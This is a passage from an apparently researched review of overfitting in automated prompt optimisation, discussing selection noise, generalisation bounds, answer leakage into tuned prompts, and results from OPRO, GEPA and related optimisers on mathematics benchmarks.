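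In practice, we can measure the relevant noise from paired differences. For each item, subtract the seed prompt's 0 or 1 from the candidate's. The result is 0 wherever both prompts succeed or both fail, so the shared difficulty of the items drops out. If the two prompts disagree on a share d of the items and the candidate is better by Δ overall, the standard deviation of these differences is

σ_Δ = √(d − Δ²)

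*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri et al., 2026) reports a σ_Δ of 0.24 in one run on MATH-500 problems, so the two prompts' results differed on about 6% of the problems. If the results were independent and each prompt had 85% accuracy, close to that solver's baseline, they would differ on about 25%.

They estimate the winner's false gain as (σ_Δ/√n) × √(2 ln k), which they describe as an order-of-magnitude heuristic. It is probably too high. It uses √(2 ln k) in place of the smaller m(k), and it includes the seed prompt's luck, which makes up about half of the variance in a paired difference but is the same in every comparison, so it can't favour one candidate over another. (In Hu and Tang's experiments, the part specific to each candidate was 44% to 60% of the variance.) Dividing σ_Δ by √2 removes the seed prompt's part. With both corrections,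 σ_Δ = 0.24 and 20 prompts give an expected false gain of 5.8 points on 30 problems and 1.4 on 500, compared with 10.7 and 2.6 from the heuristic.

In DSPy's log, the ten prompts that reached validation solved an average of 19.7 of the 45 problems, and the winner solved 24, a lead of 4.3. If the solver had a 50% chance of solving each of a third of the problems, ten copies of one prompt would produce a lead of 3.0 by luck, and ten independent scores would produce a lead of 5.1. The winner may therefore be no better than the rest, judging by the validation scores alone. The AIME 2025 results are fair evidence that it beats the seed prompt, but the tutorial did not test the other eight prompts there.

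### Revising after every score

Everything so far assumes that someone writes all k prompts before scoring any of them. In prompt refinement, people use the score of each prompt to decide what to try next. Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis, and it can inflate a score much more than picking the best prompt from a fixed list.

Suppose a prompt writer has 40 optional sentences, none of which helps in general. Each one changes the result on 2 of 100 problems, and each change is equally likely to correct a wrong answer or spoil a right one. By chance, about ten of the sentences will correct two answers. Adding any one of these raises the score by only 2 points. If the writer puts all ten into one prompt and their effects don't overlap, the score on the same 100 problems rises by 20 points, but the prompt does no better than before on new problems.

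The best-of-k formula with k = 41 doesn't apply here, even though the writer tested only 41 prompts, because the writer put the last prompt together from the earlier scores. Depending on those scores, it could have been any of 2⁴⁰ combinations, about a trillion, and a correction has to allow for all of them. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain that correcting for many tests is easy when the analyst fixes the list without looking at the data, but the same corrections fail when each choice depends on earlier results. They cite a simulation by David Freedman in which selecting promising variables and then fitting a regression to them on the same data gave apparently significant relationships where none existed.

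For t candidates fixed in advance and n test items, the largest error in the scores grows like √(ln t / n). *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) explains that when people use earlier scores to choose later candidates, the error can grow like √(t/n) in the worst case, so a test set could be worthless once people have tried more candidates than it has items. The paper also cites a study of about a hundred Kaggle machine-learning competitions, in which fresh test data showed little overfitting.

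Hu and Tang tested an ordinary refinement loop in which small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for two text-classification tasks and GSM8K. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a fixed selection set. The model read failures only from a separate pool, so leaked content could not raise the selection score. After about 20 rounds with 16 selection items, the final selection score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out items. With 256 selection items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

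At the rates of disagreement Hu and Tang report, choosing the best of a fixed list of 80 equally good prompts on 16 items would inflate the score by roughly 7 to 19 points. So this loop was about as bad as a fixed list, or slightly worse, and far from the worst case. One reason may be what they call lock-in. A prompt that won by luck has an inflated score, which its successors must beat on the same problems, and most rewrites don't share that luck. Consistent with this, replacing an already selected prompt overstated the gain by 5.2 points on average, compared with 9.7 predicted for fresh items. Hu and Tang did not isolate lock-in as the cause, and it would also have a drawback, because the same lucky score can make the loop reject a real improvement.

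### The argument that prompts are too short to overfit

A neural network has billions of adjustable numbers and can memorise its training data. A prompt is a few words or a few pages of text, so it has much less room for memorised answers. This is the main theoretical reason to think prompt overfitting is a small problem.

To make it exact, suppose that a prompt can be described in b bits, using a code that someone fixed before seeing the items. There are at most 2ᵇ such prompts. For any one of them, the probability that its score on n independently drawn items exceeds its true accuracy by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²), a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality. The probability that this happens to at least one of the 2ᵇ prompts is at most 2ᵇ times as large. Setting that product equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

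ε = √( (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

With probability at least 1 − δ, no prompt of b bits scores more than ε above its true accuracy. This bound covers every such prompt at once, so it holds however the optimiser chose its prompt, even if it revised the prompt in response to earlier scores.

The phrases OPRO finds are about ten tokens long. Arora and Zhang count English at about 1 bit per character, or roughly 4 bits per token, so a ten-token phrase takes about 40 bits. With 1,000 items and δ = 0.05, ε is then 12 points. If we instead treat some 50,000 possible tokens as equally likely, the phrase takes 156 bits and ε is 24 points. The 46-point rise on GSM8K from no phrase to "Take a deep breath" is larger than either figure, so overfitting alone could not explain it. But both figures are too large for us to tell whether that phrase is better than "Break this down".

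In *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023) got much tighter results with image classifiers. Their prompts were short phrases, one for each class of image, and the classifier chose the class whose phrase best matched the picture. They built the phrases greedily, one token at a time, trying a large vocabulary at each step and keeping whichever token gave the fewest errors on the training images.

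To count bits, they used a PAC-Bayes bound, which gives each prompt a probability P(q), fixed in advance, instead of treating all prompts alike. Theirs came from a language model, so natural phrases are cheap and gibberish is expensive:

true error ≤ training error + √( (−ln P(q) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1) )

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the prompts for the larger model had a training error of 2.3% and a test error of 2.8%. The bound on test error was 6.3%, or 12.8% with all tokens treated as equally likely. For handwritten prompts on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the test error was 25.6% and the bound was 31.9%. Randomly changing some of the training labels lowered accuracy on the training and test images together, which suggests that the prompts couldn't memorise the wrong labels.

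These results are impressive, but the image collections have tens of thousands of training images or more. With only 20 images per class, the CIFAR-10 prompts had a training error of 2.0% and a test error of 13.8%, and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the errors were 15.6% and 36.7%. These gaps of 12 and 21 points are serious overfitting, even though the prompts were very short. (The bounds were about 63% in both cases.) The random-label test would probably also give a different result for a long mathematics prompt, because the prompt would have room to list wrong answers word for word.

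Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) note in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* that bounds of this type usually exceed 100% error when there are few items. To tighten them, they show the language model a sentence about the task before it assigns the prompt a probability, which makes relevant prompts more probable and so reduces their penalty in the bound. For detecting hate speech, with 150 to 300 examples, their best upper bound on the error was 46.8%, for the prompt "Is this hate speech?", which had a test error of 11.2%. A much longer prompt, tuned for accuracy alone, had a lower training error (8.7% against 13.1%) but a higher test error (14.1%). The argument that longer prompts overfit more predicts this result, although the confidence intervals of the test errors overlap.

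A prompt of 1,200 tokens is roughly the length of DSPy's winning prompt. At 4 bits per token, b is 4,800, and with 45 validation problems ε is 608 points. A score can't be wrong by more than 100 points, so the bound is uninformative. With 45 problems, this is true of any prompt longer than about 31 tokens. Reducing ε to 10 points for the 1,200-token prompt would take about 166,000 problems. This isn't evidence that the long prompt overfits, but its length gives no assurance that it doesn't.

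### Counting what the optimiser learns

A prompt's length overstates how much of its content came from the test items. Arora and Zhang suggest counting only what we would have to tell an expert who knows everything published before the test items existed and nothing since. Advising this expert to prove a bound and then find an example that reaches it would take very few bits, but giving them the value 41/800 would take more.

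A related approach is to limit what the optimiser can find out. Videau, Leite and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Pre-Prompt Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning*, select worked examples from a pool of about 1,000 solved problems and put them before every question. At each step, their program compares a changed selection with the best one so far on the training problems, and the optimiser learns only which of the two did better. That is one bit. After c comparisons there are at most 2ᶜ possible outcomes, however long the prompts are, so c can replace b in the formula. (For comparisons among κ prompts at a time, the number is κᶜ.)

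With 100 comparisons, the bound is 30 points on 400 GSM8K problems and 7 points on all 7,473 training problems. One of the prompts, with eight worked examples, was 1,651 tokens long, and counting its text at 4 bits per token would give a bound of 239 points on the 400 problems. Random search draws every candidate without looking at earlier results, so it amounts to choosing from a fixed list of 100 prompts. This gives it a smaller bound, 10 points on the 400 problems, but it finds prompts with lower training scores.

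The method produced large gains on test problems. With Llama 2 70B, four selected examples raised GSM8K accuracy from 56.8% with the standard examples to 68.2%. There were also signs of overfitting, roughly where the theory predicts them. When the 400 problems were used to select 12 or 16 worked examples, going from 50 comparisons to 100 lowered test accuracy in six of eight cases, while random search kept improving. With the full training set, test accuracy rose in seven of eight cases. Many of these changes are only one or two percentage points, about the standard error on the 1,319 test problems, so the overall pattern is better evidence than any single case.

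We can count outcomes the same way for DSPy's GEPA run, because its validation results affect only which prompt the program revises next and which it returns. If we treat the number of rounds as fixed at 21, the pool holds at most one prompt in the first round, two in the second and so on, with at most 22 to choose from at the end. That gives at most 22! possible outcomes (1 × 2 × … × 22) and an ε of 76 points, which is far smaller than 608 but still too large to help judge a gain of 15.6.

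## What tuned prompts score on problems they were not tuned on

Those bounds are too loose to show how much of a gain is real, so the best evidence comes from running tuned prompts on new problems. In most such experiments on math problems, part of the gain remains. The share varies widely from run to run, and some tuned prompts score lower than the seed prompts they replaced.

### School arithmetic with OPRO

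OPRO's developers tuned short phrases on a fixed sample of about 260 GSM8K training problems and then tested them on the benchmark's 1,319 test problems. With PaLM 2-L as the solver, the starting phrase "Let's solve the problem" scored 60.5% on the sample and 60.8% on the test. "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step" scored 80.2% on both. A gain of 19.7 points in tuning was still 19.4 points on new problems. (The developers list the phrases with the highest test scores, which favours phrases that held up well.)

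Less of the gain carried over to the test with text-bison, another Google model. Its score on the tuning sample rose 13.0 points, from 57.1% with no phrase to 70.1% with a paragraph of instructions. On the test, the gain was at most 7.6 points, from 56.8% with no phrase to 64.4%, the best score listed for the same solver and optimiser.

The gaps were wider on Big-Bench Hard, a set of 23 mostly non-mathematical reasoning tasks. OPRO tuned prompts on at most 50 problems per task, and tuning accuracy was often 5 to 20 points above test accuracy. Gaps of this size are unsurprising with so few problems and up to 1,600 candidate prompts in a default run.

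The developers argued that overfitting does less harm when every candidate prompt overfits to a similar extent, because the highest tuning score still identifies the best one. That is a fair point, but candidates often overfit to different extents. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) tuned the instructions for a panel of three GPT-5.5 Chat agents that check whether evidence supports a claim. Two of the tuned versions each got 16 of 24 development items right, one more than the original instructions. On 120 new items, those two versions got 71 and 61 right, and the original got 64. Repeated runs of the original differ by about four items, so noise could account for some of the gap, but the tied development scores gave no basis for choosing between the two versions.

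### GEPA on a later exam

Agrawal and colleagues tuned prompts on AIME problems from 2022 to 2024 and tested them five times on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. GPT-4.1 Mini's score rose from 49.33% to 59.33%, or from 74 to 89 correct answers out of 150. The score of Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, rose from 27.33% to 32.00%, or seven more correct answers. DSPy's tutorial also reports a 10-point gain for GPT-4.1 Mini on the same exam. The agreement between the two GPT-4.1 Mini tuning runs is encouraging, but the second adds little evidence about other exams because both were tested on the same 30 problems.

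Other optimisers did worse on the same test. The table shows GPT-4.1 Mini's scores on AIME 2025 and on LiveBench-Math, another set of mathematics problems.

| Optimiser | AIME 2025 | LiveBench-Math |
|---|---|---|
| none (seed prompt) | 49.33% | 58.20% |
| Trace | 45.33% | 60.74% |
| TextGrad | 46.67% | 63.84% |
| MIPROv2, instructions only | 48.67% | 60.97% |
| MIPROv2, with worked examples | 51.33% | 61.84% |
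| GEPA | 59.33% | 64.13% |

Tuning a prompt on three earlier years of AIME did not always improve its score on AIME 2025. Three of the five optimisers produced prompts that scored below the seed prompt, although all five improved the LiveBench-Math score. These AIME losses are small enough to be chance, but with Qwen3 8B, MIPROv2 lowered the AIME score from 27.33% to 20.00%.

A prompt can also help a solver it was not tuned for. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 52.67% on AIME 2025 with a prompt that Agrawal and colleagues had tuned with Qwen3 8B. The improvement over the untuned prompt was about a third of the gain from tuning on GPT-4.1 Mini directly.

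They also plot the "generalisation gap", the difference between a tuned prompt's validation and test scores, and report that it is now smaller for instructions written by reflecting on failures. This measure leaves out the seed prompt, so it would not detect a shrinking lead over the seed, like that of DSPy's winning prompt.

Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse on the 2022–2024 problems, searching for a prompt that would lower GPT-5 Mini's score without contradicting the task. The resulting prompt included irrelevant facts, such as that honey never spoils, next to the rule for formatting the answer. On AIME 2025 it cut accuracy from 76% to 10%, because the model ended most responses with the literal placeholder from the format rule instead of a number. This failure does not depend on the content of any problem, which is presumably why it carried over to the new exam. Helpful format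 rules should carry over for the same reason.

### Recoveries, regressions and churn

A change in accuracy doesn't reveal how many answers changed. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, count the changes item by item. A recovery is an item that the solver gets wrong with the old prompt and right with the new one, and a regression is the reverse. With R recoveries and G regressions,

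net change N = R − G

churn C = R + G

A prompt that fixes two problems and breaks none has the same net change as one that fixes ten and breaks eight, but the churn is 2 in the first case and 18 in the second. Churn also determines how far to trust the net change. The share of items on which two prompts disagree is C/n, and putting this into the earlier formula for paired differences gives the standard error of the change in accuracy:

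SE = √(C − N²/n) / n

When N is small, this is close to √C / n. A gain of two problems out of 50 has a standard error of 2.8 points if the churn is 2, and 8.5 points if it is 18.

Mitra and Mahmud built an optimiser around these counts. GPT-5 rewrites the prompt up to three times, and from the second round its input also shows which items the last rewrite fixed and which it broke. They tested the prompts on GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini at temperature 0, with tasks in law, general knowledge, instruction following, privacy and mathematics. In the 17 runs that returned an edited prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the validation items and 5.2 points on the test items.

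Two runs produced more than half of that test gain. GPT-4.1 Mini improved by 26.3 points at removing private details from requests and by 23.8 points at obeying format constraints. Without those two runs, the average gain is 6.4 points in validation and 2.5 on the test. The validation items were not fully held out, because GPT-5 read the ones that changed, so Mitra and Mahmud treat the validation gains as tuning results.

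The AIME run used 58 problems from 2022 to 2024 for feedback and 32 for validation. GPT-5's first rewrite of the prompt raised GPT-4.1 Mini's validation score from 20 to 22 out of 32, a gain of 6.2 percentage points. The next two rewrites scored lower, so the program returned the first. With that prompt, GPT-4.1 Mini solved 15 of the 30 problems on AIME 2025, compared with 16 with the seed prompt. It solved three problems it had missed with the seed prompt and missed four it had solved.

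On the other mathematical test, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions, the two scores moved the opposite way. With GPT-4o-mini, the validation score fell by one question out of 25. The test score rose by one out of 66, as six wrong answers became right and five right answers became wrong. Neither result is distinguishable from no effect.

Random variation between runs probably doesn't explain all of these changes. Running an unchanged prompt twice on 42 instruction-following items changed one result, whereas using an edited prompt changed ten. In three runs with one prompt, GPT-4o-mini solved four, three and four AIME problems. So rewriting a prompt can change which problems a model gets right while leaving the total about the same.

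An earlier run with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, shows why the seed prompt's scores matter. The seed prompt scored 62.5% in validation and 26.7% on AIME 2025, a gap of 36 points. The tuned prompt scored 78.1% and 33.3%, a gap of 45 points. Tuning raised the validation score by 15.6 points and the test score by 6.7, so overfitting accounts for about 9 points of the final gap. Without the seed prompt's scores, the whole gap would look like severe overfitting.

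### Why two tests on the same exam disagree

Tuned prompts raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score on AIME 2025 by 10 points in Agrawal and colleagues' study but lowered it by 3.3 points in Mitra and Mahmud's. The two procedures differ in several ways that could explain the gap.

One difference between the studies is the seed prompt. The second study's seed prompt already tells the solver that it is a competition mathematician and specifies an exact line for the final answer, so tuning may have had fewer format errors to fix. That prompt scored 53.3%, compared with 49.3% for GEPA's seed prompt.

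In DSPy's run of GEPA, GPT-5 read full written solutions and put methods from them into the prompt. Mitra and Mahmud instead gave it the correct answers without solutions and told it not to reuse the scenario of any problem it had seen. This should reduce leaked answers, but it may also keep out useful mathematics. Their search was also shorter, with at most 360 attempts at tuning problems over three rewrites, while GEPA used 1,839 on the AIME with Qwen3 8B.

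Chance alone could explain the disagreement, though. With a churn of 7 on 30 problems, the standard error is 8.8 points. If a rewrite fixes five problems and breaks two on average, its true gain is 10 points, but it will still score below the seed prompt about 9% of the time, assuming fixes and breaks are independent Poisson variables. The loss is therefore weak evidence against GEPA's result. Several tuning runs of each method, tested on more than one exam, would be needed to tell whether the difference is real.

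However, the results show no sign that the rewrite had a hidden benefit. GPT-4o-mini solved two problems on the same exam with the rewritten prompt and five with the seed prompt.

### More problems from the same collection

A larger test set gives much clearer results. Giummarra and colleagues shuffled the 500 problems of MATH-500 and used 150 for feedback, 100 for validation and 250 for testing. They ran two open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, on their own computers to solve the problems. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the changes to the prompts.

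One study compared GEPA with SkillOpt, an optimiser that makes small edits to a separate document of advice and keeps an edit only if the resulting score beats the best so far. SkillOpt used 50 of the validation problems to decide which edits to keep.

| Solver | Optimiser | Gain in validation | Test accuracy | Gain on the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | GEPA | 6.0 | 85.2% → 90.8% | 5.6 |
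| Qwen3.8-27B | GEPA | 5.1 | 82.8% → 90.4% | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | SkillOpt | 6.0 | 85.2% → 85.6% | 0.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | SkillOpt | 6.0 | 82.8% → 86.4% | 3.6 |

(GEPA's validation gains are on a composite score that also gives credit for well-formatted answers and completed requests, so they aren't strictly comparable with its test gains. On the composite score, DeepSeek's test gain was 4.4.)

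GEPA's gains carried over to the new problems on both solvers. DeepSeek had 18 recoveries and 4 regressions, and Qwen had 22 and 3. By the churn formula, the standard errors are 1.8 and 1.9 points, so the gains are three to four times their standard errors. This is much stronger evidence than any of the AIME results, but the transfer is also easier because the new problems come from the same collection and follow the same answer conventions. DeepSeek's gain came mostly from answers that were now complete or in the expected format.

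With each solver, SkillOpt solved three more of the 50 selection problems, but with DeepSeek it gained almost nothing on the test. The final advice document mixed general strategies with facts about particular training problems, such as a special case of a triangle with sides 8, 15 and 17. With Qwen, the test gain of 3.6 points is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study. The two SkillOpt results are compatible with each other, since the 95% interval for their difference, −0.8 to 7.6 points, includes zero.

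The Qwen figures come from a second run of the whole procedure. In the first, GEPA raised accuracy from 80.4% to 85.2%. But 40 requests failed with the seed prompt and 26 with GEPA's prompt, and each failure counted as a wrong answer. The seed prompt's 14 extra failures amount to 5.6 points, more than the 4.8-point gain. In the second run, only one request failed with each prompt, so failures can't explain the gain. Giummarra and colleagues chose the second run as their main result after seeing both, because it ran without interruption. That choice is reasonable, but the second run isn't a completely fresh test because they had already used the same 250 test problems in the first.

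### Simulating prompts with no real advantage

Could anyone have told from the validation scores that GEPA's gain would last and SkillOpt's wouldn't? Giummarra and colleagues tried to answer this with a simulation of what luck alone would produce, known as a null distribution. It complements the best-of-k formula because it uses the actual item scores instead of assuming a normal distribution. For SkillOpt with DeepSeek, it works as follows:

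1. For each of the 50 selection problems, subtract the starting score from the selected document's score. The result is −1, 0 or 1.
2. Subtract the average from all 50 differences, so that the overall gain becomes zero.
3. Resample the differences, flipping the sign of each at random, and take their average. This is the apparent gain of an imaginary candidate with no real advantage.
4. Do this for 20 candidates, the number that SkillOpt scored, and keep the largest gain.
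5. Repeat the procedure 20,000 times.

The median of the largest gains was 6.2 points and the 95th percentile was 9.8. SkillOpt's actual gain was 6.0. The best of twenty useless edits would therefore gain at least that much more than half the time, and the near-zero result on the test is about what we should expect.

GEPA scored only three candidates on 100 validation problems, so luck could inflate the best score much less. In the simulation, luck alone produced a median gain of 1.9 points and a 95th percentile of 4.9. The actual gain was 6.0 points, and it carried over to the test.

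The simulation takes little compute because it needs only item scores that the optimiser has already collected. Like the formula, it includes the luck in the starting scores, which probably makes its estimate too high, and ignores the effect of revising after every score, which can make the estimate too low. Giummarra and colleagues call it a diagnostic and warn against using it as a threshold for accepting prompts. They did not save the data needed to repeat it for the second Qwen run, so it has been tried on only two mathematics cases.

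### When the tuned prompt loses badly

The largest loss in a mathematical test comes from *MAGE* (Singh, 2026), which reimplements GEPA and tests it on harder GSM8K-style problems that each need three or four operations. GPT-4o-mini was the solver, with 30 problems for tuning and 50 for the test. The seed prompt scored 62.4% on the test, while GEPA's prompts averaged 34.0% over five runs. Singh's own optimiser, which adds a memory of earlier prompts among other things, averaged 46.4%. An untuned step-by-step prompt scored 70.0%.

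Singh attributes the collapse to overfitting, because with 30 tuning problems a cluster of similar failures can push the prompt towards a narrow strategy. This is plausible, but the tuning scores don't fit it well. In the one run with published tuning scores, the seed prompt got 33.3% of the tuning problems right, 29 points below its test score. If both sets were random draws from the same collection, a gap that large would arise less than 1% of the time. The tuned prompt scored 40.0% on the tuning problems, fairly close to the 34.0% average on the test.

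The seed prompt's 62.4% is therefore the odd number. If Singh measured it with different settings, such as a different rule for extracting answers, GEPA's prompts may have been no worse than the seed. The paper also flags some of its other tuning scores as impossible, since no whole number of problems out of 30 gives 41.7%. It says the tuning scores match a trajectory in the original GEPA paper, whose six main benchmarks don't include GSM8K. Small tuning sets are risky, but we can't tell from this experiment how risky they are.

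A question-answering test by Giummarra and colleagues shows the same warning sign. With Qwen, SkillOpt raised the selection score from 62.0% to 77.6%, but the test score fell from 82.2% to 78.9%. A gain of 15.6 points on 100 items is unlikely to be luck. But the starting selection score was also 20 points below the starting test score, a gap too large for chance. The tuning setup probably differed from the test setup, and SkillOpt may have corrected a fault that existed only during tuning. Comparing the seed prompt's scores on the two sets before tuning begins would catch such a problem.

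### Harder and related problems

In practice, new problems are often harder than the ones used for tuning, or come from a different source. Fu and colleagues tested prompts in both situations. They tuned prompts on puzzles with three objects and tested them on puzzles with five and seven. Some were deduction puzzles, where the solver works out an order from clues, and others were tracking puzzles, where the solver follows objects as people swap them. They also tuned prompts on GSM8K and tested them on SVAMP and MultiArith, two other collections of arithmetic word problems.

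The TextReg paper compares three optimisers that revise prompts using written criticism from GPT-4o. TextGrad and REVOLVE are existing methods. TextReg, which the paper introduces, filters out criticism that applies only to particular examples and discourages long prompts. The table averages the results over four small open-weight solvers, with four tuning runs for each optimiser.

| Test | Untuned step-by-step prompt | TextGrad | REVOLVE | TextReg |
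|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction, 5 objects | 55.2% | 49.8% | 51.8% | 56.9% |
| Deduction, 7 objects | 49.3% | 46.1% | 46.4% | 51.5% |
| Tracking, 5 objects | 56.5% | 59.4% | 62.3% | 68.4% |
| Tracking, 7 objects | 52.0% | 57.7% | 58.8% | 64.1% |
| SVAMP | 87.4% | 84.5% | 86.2% | 87.0% |
| MultiArith | 95.6% | 93.3% | 95.3% | 95.7% |

Tuning did not improve scores on arithmetic. TextReg's prompts did about as well as an untuned request for step-by-step reasoning, and TextGrad's scored two to three points lower. Most of TextGrad's deficit comes from one solver, Phi-3.5 Mini, which lost about 10 points on both collections. With that solver, REVOLVE's prompts did worse than the untuned prompt on all six tests.

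On the tracking puzzles, by contrast, all three optimisers beat the untuned prompt on average. With Llama 3.1 8B, TextReg raised accuracy on puzzles with seven objects from 48.5% to 76.6%, even though tuning had used only puzzles with three. A procedure for recording every swap works for any number of objects, which may be why it transferred so well. School arithmetic has no comparable missing procedure, and asking for step-by-step reasoning already provides most of the benefit there.

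Fu and colleagues tuned the prompts with a fifth model, Qwen2.5-7B, so the solvers used in testing were new as well. A poor score could therefore mean that a prompt suited easier problems or a different model. Results on new three-object puzzles would help to separate these causes from ordinary overfitting, but the main results don't include any. Still, TextReg outperforms the other optimisers fairly consistently, which supports the idea that rules tied to particular examples do little good elsewhere.

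### When the prompt contains the answers

Mitra and Mahmud tested how much leaked test items can inflate a score by leaking them on purpose. They used a legal classification task in which the solver decides whether a courtroom statement counts as hearsay, and ran an earlier version of their optimiser for two rounds with 30 training items. When the feedback excluded the 64 test items, the number of correct answers on them rose from 44 to 47 (73.4%). When the feedback included them, the number rose to 61 (95.3%).

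Giving the optimiser access to the test accounted for 14 of the 17 extra correct answers. This result comes from a single run on yes-or-no questions, and answers to mathematics problems may leak into prompts at a different rate. But the AIME also gives full marks for a bare final answer, so copying answers into a prompt would raise scores there too.

In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) used GEPA to tune an agent that searches documents and writes reports with citations. The agent was based on GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5 rewrote its prompts. The score runs from 0 to 1 and depends mainly on whether the cited sources exist and support the claims. They used 24 tasks for feedback, 24 for validation and 500 for the test. No topic appeared in more than one set, so a memorised fact about a training topic could not help on the test.

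| Run | Gain in validation | Gain on new topics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.079 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.112 |

All three runs still produced gains on new topics, but on average only half of the validation gain remained. The share that remained ranged from 39% to 76%, even though the runs differed only in their random seed. A single tuning run, the norm in the mathematical experiments, therefore gives an unreliable estimate of how much an optimiser overfits.

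Nearly half of the winning prompt from the first run consisted of training questions with their answers. Yet the prompt gained only 0.090 on those 24 questions, hardly more than the 0.079 it gained on new topics. The included answers probably helped little because the agent already answered 92% of those questions acceptably with the seed prompt, and because knowing an answer doesn't produce a good citation. The hearsay test, by contrast, scored only whether the answer was correct.

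Lumer and colleagues conclude that the gap between validation and test scores came from choosing the best prompt by a noisy score on few tasks. Given the spread of the test results, choosing the best of seven equally good prompts on 24 tasks would produce a false gain of about 0.06. The seed prompt also happened to score 0.03 lower in validation than on the test. Together these account for roughly three quarters of the 0.123 gap in the first run, which supports their conclusion.

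They then removed the memorised answers and kept the general rules, such as checking that a page supports the specific claim. On 100 new tasks, this shorter prompt gained 0.047, compared with 0.083 for the full prompt, and the difference could be due to chance. The same experiment would be easy to run on DSPy's AIME prompt by deleting 41/800 and the other leaked answers.

The kind of feedback also mattered. The tuned prompts gained 0.075 on new topics when GPT-5.5 received separate scores with comments, but lost 0.021 when it received a single overall score. There were only two runs of each kind, and OPRO's results on GSM8K show that an optimiser can find useful phrases from scores alone. But a long prompt for an agent has many more parts that could be at fault, and a single score doesn't identify which one to change.

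GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 Chat are the strongest solvers in these experiments, but both were tested on tasks other than mathematics. The mathematical results come from smaller or older models, from PaLM 2-L to Qwen3.8-27B, and may not carry over to a model such as GPT-6 Astra, because a stronger solver makes fewer mistakes for a prompt to fix. In Mitra and Mahmud's experiment, GPT-4.1 Mini with the seed prompt correctly answered at least 95% of the college mathematics questions in the feedback set, so their program skipped the tuning.

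## When a higher score is a gain in capability

GEPA's prompts kept their gains on 250 MATH-500 problems that weren't used in tuning, so overfitting can't explain those gains. But that doesn't show that the two solvers, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, did better mathematics.

A higher score can support three claims: that the new prompt works better on the problems tested, that it works better on new problems of the same kind, and that the model can do more than before. A test on new problems can establish the second claim, but the third needs several further premises.

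### From a prompt gain to a capability gain

Taken literally, a new prompt can't increase what a model is able to do, because the weights stay the same. Giummarra and colleagues define a practical ceiling, s_max, as the best score that any text could get from a model while the weights, the sampling settings and the scoring stay fixed. If s_base is the score with the seed prompt, the headroom is

H = s_max − s_base

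A higher score reflects a gain in capability when the highest score the model can reach with any prompt has risen, which normally requires new weights. A better prompt brings the model's score closer to that maximum without raising it, so the improvement is a prompt gain.

People who say that a prompt improved a model's mathematics usually mean something looser, namely that the model now does mathematics it wasn't doing before. The argument for that runs as follows:

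1. The solver scores higher with the new prompt on the problems tested.
2. It also scores higher on new problems of the same kind.
3. When a problem's score goes from 0 to 1, the solver had failed to find the answer before and has now found it.
4. The solver supplied the mathematics itself and didn't take it from the prompt.
5. It used no more computation than before.
6. The problems, the reference answers and the scoring program stayed the same.

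Therefore the solver is doing mathematics that it wasn't doing before.

Overfitting invalidates the step from the first line of this argument to the second. The other four premises can fail even when the whole gain carries over to new problems.

### Answers that the scoring program couldn't read

Giummarra and colleagues divide gains into three layers. A reasoning gain means the solver gets the substance right where it used to get it wrong. An answer-realisation gain means it turns what it has worked out into a complete final answer in a form the scoring program accepts. A reliability gain means more requests to the model return a response. They describe these layers as ways of interpreting a result, since one score can mix all three.

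DeepSeek's gain on the MATH-500 test came almost entirely from answer realisation. The number of correct answers rose from 213 to 227 out of 250, and Giummarra and colleagues examined all 22 problems whose result had changed. Of the 18 that went from wrong to right, six had already been right but in the wrong format. For example, the solver had written 106 where the reference answer was 106°, or E where it was (E). In the other 12, the solver had reached its 4,096-token limit without printing an answer. Giummarra and colleagues found no case in which GEPA's prompt corrected reasoning that was visibly wrong.

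The prompt is mostly about format. It tells the model to give only a boxed answer, to prefer 12π to 37.7, and to put the letter of a multiple-choice answer in brackets. These rules suit MATH-500's reference answers, but the bracket rule would be useless on the AIME.

The 12 missing answers are harder to classify. The token limit covered the solver's hidden reasoning as well as its visible answer, and since no visible text appeared, the reasoning had probably used the whole limit. A rule against printing explanations couldn't have saved those tokens. The new prompt must have shortened the reasoning or led the solver to a different approach, and one could fairly call that a change in reasoning.

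Still, a higher token limit might have raised the score as much as the new prompt did. If the scoring program had accepted the six equivalent answers and more tokens had let the solver finish the other 12 correctly, the seed prompt would have got 231 problems right. GEPA's prompt failed on three problems that the seed prompt had solved, because its answers were missing or cut off. With those restored, it would have got 230, so the two prompts would be about level. Nobody has run this test, but it would take only a few dozen requests.

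### Requests that never came back

In Giummarra and colleagues' tests, a request that failed scored 0, which could account for GEPA's whole gain in Qwen's first run. The second run had far fewer failures:

| Prompt (Qwen, second run) | Accuracy, all 250 problems | Requests answered | Accuracy on answered requests | Gain over seed on problems both answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 82.8% | 249 | 83.1% | – |
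| GEPA | 90.4% | 249 | 90.8% | 7.3 points |
| SkillOpt | 86.4% | 241 | 89.6% | 3.8 |
| Handwritten | 86.8% | 249 | 87.2% | 3.6 |

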